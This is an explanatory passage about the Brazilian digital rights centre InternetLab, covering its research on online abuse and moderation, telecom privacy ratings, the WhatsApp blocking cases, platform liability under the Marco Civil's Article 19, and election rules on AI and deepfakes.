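*Educação na Mira*, a 2023 InternetLab study, examines facial recognition in Brazilian public schools. The state chooses the technology, and the people it watches are mostly children. Pupils cannot leave school as easily as Twitter users who dislike the moderation can leave the platform. The jurists' rule on live facial recognition applied only to security bodies, so it would not by itself have covered a school that scans its pupils' faces.

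*O Corpo é o Código* ("The body is the code"), from 2016, uses court rulings to study the sharing of intimate images without the consent of the person in them. Congress did not make this a specific crime until two years later, so victims and judges had to rely on older offences. Rulings show how the law treats victims who sue, but they are a poor guide to how common the abuse is, because many victims never go to court.

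Victims who win in court may still have to live with the images. A book about online misogyny, available on the website of InternetLab (2025), describes a journalist whose employer began to receive calls demanding her dismissal. She was out of work within two months. She brought four lawsuits, and in 2010 a court sentenced the man responsible to almost two years in prison, but in 2014 the images still came up first in a search for her name. In another case, a São Paulo court ordered a student association to pay R$50,000 to a woman who had been photographed in intimate scenes with her boyfriend at a party twelve years earlier.

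MonitorA, a project with the feminist magazine AzMina, has tracked online abuse of women candidates since the 2020 municipal elections. Outside observers can collect only posts that are still online, so their data can show abuse that platforms have failed to remove, but not how much they had already taken down.

### InternetLab's position on hate speech

The Perspective study shows the risk of removing too much, while MonitorA and the work on intimate images document harm from posts that stay up. The same words often appear in both harmless and abusive posts. An insult that a drag queen uses for a friend becomes abuse when a stranger sends it to a candidate. A platform that lowers the score at which it removes posts catches more abuse but also more banter, and may still miss politely phrased hatred.

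Intimate images are the easier case because the harm lies in the lack of consent, and the person in the picture can say she never gave it. The Marco Civil already allows victims to demand that platforms remove such images without a court order.

InternetLab accepts automated moderation of hate speech but wants people to supervise it. Brito Cruz and colleagues told the Colombian court that large platforms cannot do without AI because their users post so much. They attribute its biases partly to training data that are incomplete, one-sided or out of date, and partly to what systems learn from users' behaviour. They argue that better data can reduce the errors, but that some will always remain because language and circumstances keep changing.

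They support this with a case in which Meta removed photographs of a transgender couple who were raising money for surgery, bare-chested but with their nipples covered. InternetLab sent comments to Meta's Oversight Board, which reversed the decision and called for clearer rules. An actual removal is firmer evidence of silencing than a toxicity score, although the submission does not establish whether software or a person made the original decision.

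The submission asks platforms to publish clear rules in their users' languages, explain their decisions, allow appeals and have qualified staff review automated moderation. InternetLab also favours "layered" moderation, in which certain users or kinds of post get an extra check before removal. Its examples of such users include journalists, political activists and members of historically marginalised groups.

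This would probably have helped the drag queens, but it requires a platform to know who belongs in the protected layer. Díaz and colleagues point out that guessing users' identities from their data raises serious privacy problems, which is a difficulty for an organisation that campaigns for privacy. Appeals help people whose posts a platform has removed, but not a candidate whose abusers' posts are still online. The most useful proposal for her in the submission is probably the call for regional teams and local experts who understand the language and can follow an election as it happens.

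## Work on privacy, platform liability and elections

From 2016 to 2022 InternetLab published *Quem Defende Seus Dados?* ("Who defends your data?"), an annual rating of how well Brazil's phone and internet companies protected their customers' data, especially when the police wanted it. It was modelled on *Who Has Your Back?*, a rating of large technology companies by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group. EFF's page for the Latin American and Spanish versions, *¿Quién defiende tus datos?*, lists seven Brazilian editions, the last in 2022.

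### How the ratings worked

The 2022 edition covered six companies and asked whether each one:

- told people what data it collected, how long it kept them and who received them
- published rules for handing data to the authorities
- fought abusive laws and data requests in court
- supported privacy in public debate
- published figures on government requests, and an assessment of the risks of its data processing
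- told users when the authorities asked for their data

A company could earn a full star in each category, or a quarter, half or three quarters of a star if it met only some of the standards. InternetLab's researchers also requested their own personal data from the companies to see how the companies would respond.

Oi and TIM tied for first in 2022 with full credit in four categories, according to EFF. Oi earned one full mark for new guidelines on which data the authorities could request, on what legal basis, and how the company checked each request. It earned two more for challenging requests in court and publicly supporting privacy. The fourth was almost certainly for explaining its data policies, because its transparency reporting had clear gaps. Oi published figures on government requests for the first time and said it had filed 18 lawsuits against requests in 2021, but it did not say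 how many customers the requests affected. Like the other five companies, it published no risk assessment and received no credit for notifying users.

Despite the tie, TIM and Oi handled requests for personal data differently. The LGPD gives companies 15 days to answer people who ask what data they hold about them. TIM met the deadline, but Oi gave the researchers no information. A year earlier, Oi had sent them their subscriber details. Published policies are easier to score than conduct, and the public support category had a similar weakness. In 2021 Claro, Oi and TIM received credit for statements on cybersecurity, even though InternetLab found that they had given only generic answers to allegations of data breaches (EFF, 2021).

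### Did the ratings change the companies?

In the 2020 edition, EFF found significant progress on data protection since 2016 at half of the eight services covered. Algar went from no star to a full one for its police guidelines between 2020 and 2021, and TIM and Vivo published guidelines for the first time. Some companies also resisted broad demands. Oi, for instance, challenged an order that would have given police passwords to six months of stored call, message and location records, and asked the police to name the users they were investigating.

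It is much harder to show that InternetLab caused any of this improvement. EFF credits the reports with making companies compete on privacy, but it created the model for them, so it is not a neutral judge. It also attributes part of the improvement to the LGPD, which came into force in 2020. InternetLab changed the criteria and the list of companies over the years, so scores from different years are not fully comparable, and there was no group of similar unrated companies to compare the rated ones with.

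The ratings may well have influenced what companies published. The best sign of this is Algar's guidelines, which set out the rules for each type of data in the detail that InternetLab's criteria called for. But the ratings evidently did not persuade companies to notify users when the authorities requested their data, since no company earned credit for doing so in seven editions. Brazilian law allows notification when no secrecy rule applies but does not require it, so any change would have had to come largely from public pressure.

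### The LGPD and police access to data

InternetLab took part in the debate on data protection before Brazil had a general law on it, the LGPD. When the Ministry of Justice opened a draft to public comment in 2015, the centre followed the consultation and published summaries of the arguments. The summaries made a technical debate easier to follow, but they are not evidence that InternetLab influenced any particular clause of the law.

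Congress left data processing for public security and criminal investigations largely outside its 2018 data protection law. Police access to data therefore depends mainly on other statutes and on the courts, which have yet to settle some of the rules. In August 2026 the Supreme Court suspended a case on whether the authorities need a court order to obtain IP data, which can help them trace an internet connection to a customer. Justice Cristiano Zanin had voted to require an order except in extremely urgent cases involving a risk to life, according to Jornal de Brasília's *STF suspende julgamento sobre acesso a dados de IP sem ordem judicial* (2026).

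### The WhatsApp blocks

Access to messages had already led to a much more public conflict. Brazilian judges ordered phone and internet companies to block WhatsApp four times in 2015 and 2016 because it had not handed over data for criminal investigations:

- In February 2015 a judge in Teresina ordered a block, which an appeals court stopped before it took effect.
- In December 2015 a court in São Bernardo do Campo ordered a 48-hour block. It lasted about half a day.
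- On 2 May 2016 a judge in Lagarto, in the state of Sergipe, ordered a 72-hour block, which an appeals court lifted the next day.
- In July 2016 a judge in Duque de Caxias ordered a block until WhatsApp complied. The Supreme Court's president lifted it within hours.

The Federal Police had requested the Lagarto block, with prosecutors' support, to obtain messages for a drug trafficking investigation, according to the court's public notice, reproduced in STF's *ADPF 403*. The same judge had earlier ordered the arrest of a Facebook executive over the refusal to hand over the messages, without result. The police and prosecutors held that a company doing business in Brazil must obey Brazilian courts, as phone companies do when a judge authorises a wiretap, and that a court order has little force without an effective penalty.

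InternetLab opposed the blocks on WhatsApp and documented them on a dedicated website. Like other digital rights groups, it argued that they were disproportionate, because each was meant to put pressure on one company over one investigation but cut off a service that about 100 million Brazilians used. The groups also defended end-to-end encryption, which WhatsApp finished introducing in April 2016. Only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys to a message, so the company cannot read it. To give the police access, WhatsApp would have to change software that everyone uses, and criminals or foreign governments might exploit the same weakness.

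The comparison with wiretaps fails for encrypted messages. A phone company can connect the police to a line, but WhatsApp cannot read an encrypted message, so no penalty can make it produce the text. Blocking the service could only pressure the company to redesign it. The police are right that encryption deprives them of evidence, although they can still seek other records, such as who contacted whom, or search a suspect's phone.

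Two political parties took the matter to the Supreme Court in 2016. One case, ADPF 403, challenged the Lagarto order, and the other, ADI 5527, concerned the articles of the Marco Civil that judges had used to justify blocking. Their rapporteurs, Edson Fachin and Rosa Weber, voted in May 2020. Fachin's vote, in STF's *ADPF 403* (2023), describes encryption as a way to protect rights essential to public life in a democracy. He opposed court orders that demand access to end-to-end encrypted messages or weaken the encryption. Weber also rejected readings of the Marco Civil that would allow access to the content of messages.

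Alexandre de Moraes then asked for more time to study the cases, which suspended the judgment. They were still pending when Weber retired in September 2023. Both votes support InternetLab's position on encryption, but the opinions of two justices out of eleven do not bind lower courts.

### InternetLab's defence of Article 19

Article 19 of the Marco Civil protected platforms from paying damages for their users' posts unless they ignored a specific court order to remove them. Intimate images and copyright were exceptions, for which a notice from the person affected could be enough. Before 2014 the law was unclear, and a speaker at a Supreme Court hearing, transcribed in ITS Rio's *Vozes da Regulação* (2023), recalled that this had encouraged frivolous lawsuits by people hoping for money, as well as suits by people with real grievances.

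The case that tested Article 19 began when a woman in São Paulo state found a Facebook profile that impersonated her and insulted her friends. Facebook did not remove it when she reported it, so she sued. She won damages on appeal by arguing that the article was unconstitutional, and Facebook took the case to the Supreme Court.

InternetLab joined the case as *amicus curiae*, an outside party that gives a court information or arguments, and defended the article (InternetLab, 2018). It argued that Congress had already weighed free expression against honour, image and privacy after a public consultation that drew more than 2,000 contributions. It also argued that if a notice alone could make platforms liable, they would remove posts to avoid the risk, without a judge examining the complaint, and people could then use abusive notices to intimidate and censor others.

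The brief also claimed that liability on notice was typical of authoritarian countries, citing the laws of China, Venezuela and Russia, among others. This is its weakest argument. The European Union has also long protected hosting services on the condition that they act once they know of illegal content, and the Marco Civil itself used notices for intimate images. The brief's own examples suggest that much of the danger depends on who sends the notice and who checks it. In Venezuela, a government-linked telecoms agency decides what is illegal and can fine or block platforms. A Brazilian platform could refuse a private citizen's notice and defend itself before an independent court. The concern that cautious platforms would remove too much is stronger, because it also applies in democracies.

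### The "fake news bill"

In June 2020, the Senate passed PL 2630/2020, widely known as the "fake news bill", which would have required messaging services to keep records of the spread of widely forwarded messages. Supporters wanted to use these records to trace organised disinformation campaigns. InternetLab warned of the risks to privacy, since the records would also cover people who had merely passed a message on.

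The Chamber's later versions focused more on the duties of large platforms, including transparency about moderation. In May 2023 the deputies postponed the vote for lack of support. Google, then one of InternetLab's institutional funders, had campaigned against the bill. Congress shelved it in 2024.

Massaro and Reis (2025), who both work for InternetLab, set out the kind of platform law the centre favours in *From Shield to Scrutiny*, written for the blog of the Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies. They want legislation that covers the design of platforms and their moderation systems, provides proper oversight, and takes account of differences in size between services. A regulator could then examine how well a platform handles complaints in general, which a lawsuit over a single post rarely reveals.

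In 2021 President Jair Bolsonaro issued a provisional measure limiting platforms' power to remove posts and accounts. InternetLab (2021) asked to join ADI 6991, one of the Supreme Court cases challenging the measure. Justice Rosa Weber suspended it within days, and the Senate's president sent it back to the government.

### What the Supreme Court changed

The Court held a public hearing on Article 19 in March 2023, and Project DisCo, a technology industry blog, named InternetLab among the participants. On 26 June 2025 the Court declared the article partly unconstitutional, by eight votes to three. The majority held that the article no longer adequately protected fundamental rights and democracy. Until Congress passes a new law, the rules are roughly as follows, based on Massaro and Reis's account.

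| Content or service | When the platform is liable |
|---|---|
| Crimes and other unlawful acts in general | If it leaves the content up after a notice |
| Defamation and other crimes against honour | If it ignores a court order; copies of content that a court has already ruled illegal must come down on notice |
| Email, closed online meetings and private messaging | If it ignores a court order |
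| Paid or promoted posts, and networks of bots | Even without a notice, unless it shows that it acted diligently and in reasonable time |
| Serious crimes spread on a large scale, such as terrorism, hate crimes and child sexual abuse | If it has failed systematically to prevent or remove them |

The ruling made notice the general rule, rejecting the main point of InternetLab's 2018 brief. InternetLab's own position had also changed somewhat. Massaro and Reis accept that Article 19 had become insufficient for today's internet, and they call the ruling a middle ground. The rapporteur, Dias Toffoli, had proposed striking the article down completely and making platforms strictly liable for a wide range of content.

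They especially welcome the exception for crimes against honour. Most of the lawsuits that a Brazilian monitoring project classes as judicial harassment of journalists rely on such claims. If the Court had moved these claims to the notice system, a politician could have pressured a platform to remove a critical article without first convincing a judge.

Their main objection is that "unlawful acts" is very open-ended. A platform that faces thousands of judges with differing views has good reason to delete a lawful post about drug policy or abortion after a complaint. They also found no clear test for "systemic failure", which one judge might see in ten posts and another only in hundreds. Most of the rules apply equally to large platforms, small forums and collaborative encyclopedias, although non-profits are less able to pay for lawyers and moderators.

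Civil society groups, companies and platforms filed nine motions asking the Court to clarify the ruling (Coutinho, *No STF, Toffoli aponta ajustes em decisão sobre Marco Civil da Internet*, 2026). The justices unanimously approved a final text on 17 June 2026 and immediately closed the case (Coutinho, *STF dá 60 dias para plataformas se adequarem às novas regras*, 2026). The ruling can apply to lawsuits already under way (Jornal de Brasília, *STF aprova ajustes em tese sobre Marco Civil da Internet*, 2026).

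The final text addresses part of InternetLab's criticism. According to Richter (2026), in *STF confirma regras para responsabilizar big techs por conteúdo ilegal*, a platform is not liable if it shows reasonable doubt that the content was illegal. A careful platform can therefore defend leaving a disputed post up, although it must still judge in advance whether a court will share its doubt. The text makes less progress on systemic failure, which Richter describes as a failure to adopt measures to prevent or remove illegal content. This still leaves judges without a threshold for how much failure makes a platform liable.

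### Disinformation and election rules

InternetLab studies disinformation largely by asking people how they get and share political information. It worked with Rede Conhecimento Social, its partner in the Latin American study of how people verify information, to survey the use of messaging apps. Surveys are a sensible way to study private messaging because encryption prevents researchers from reading the conversations. But people may misremember what they shared or be reluctant to admit it, and a survey cannot establish that a false message changed anyone's vote.

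*TIC Empresas 2025* (2026), a presentation by Cetic.br, the centre that produces Brazil's main internet statistics, lists InternetLab and Rede Conhecimento Social among the references for a survey on information integrity. The other references include the OECD, the Pew Research Center and the Reuters Institute.

InternetLab has dealt with the Electoral Court partly through the Coalizão Direitos na Rede, whose members planned joint action before the court in 2022.

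In February 2024, before Congress had regulated AI, the Electoral Court set rules for its use in campaigns ahead of that year's municipal elections. Campaigns had to label content they had made or altered with AI and name the technology. Minor corrections to picture or sound quality did not need a label. The court also banned chatbots that imitate a conversation with a candidate or another real person.

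The court went further on deepfakes and banned them outright. Campaigns may not use synthetic audio or video that creates or alters the image or voice of a real person to help or harm a candidate, even with that person's permission. A candidate who breaks the rule can lose their registration or, after winning, their office. A label informs viewers who see it, but someone who forwards a clip may cut it off, and a convincing fake released just before the vote can do damage before anyone corrects it. The ban avoids relying on labels, but it also prohibits harmless uses, such as a candidate cloning their own voice to read out a manifesto.

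The 2024 rules also made platforms liable if they failed to immediately remove certain kinds of content, including hate speech and anti-democratic material, during the election period. The electoral court thus moved away from Article 19 for elections more than a year before the Supreme Court did so in general. The objection InternetLab raised in 2018 is especially strong here because a platform under pressure to act immediately has little time to tell a false accusation from a true one, and a lawful post that it restores after the vote has lost most of its value.

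The Supreme Court's 2025 ruling left the Electoral Court's special rules in place, so both sets of rules applied in 2026. In June 2026 the Supreme Court gave platforms 60 days to comply with its final text. Counted from the day of the judgment, the deadline fell on 16 August, the first day of official campaigning for the October elections. Studies of what the election rules achieved in 2026 will therefore have to separate their effects from those of the new liability rules, which began at almost the same time.
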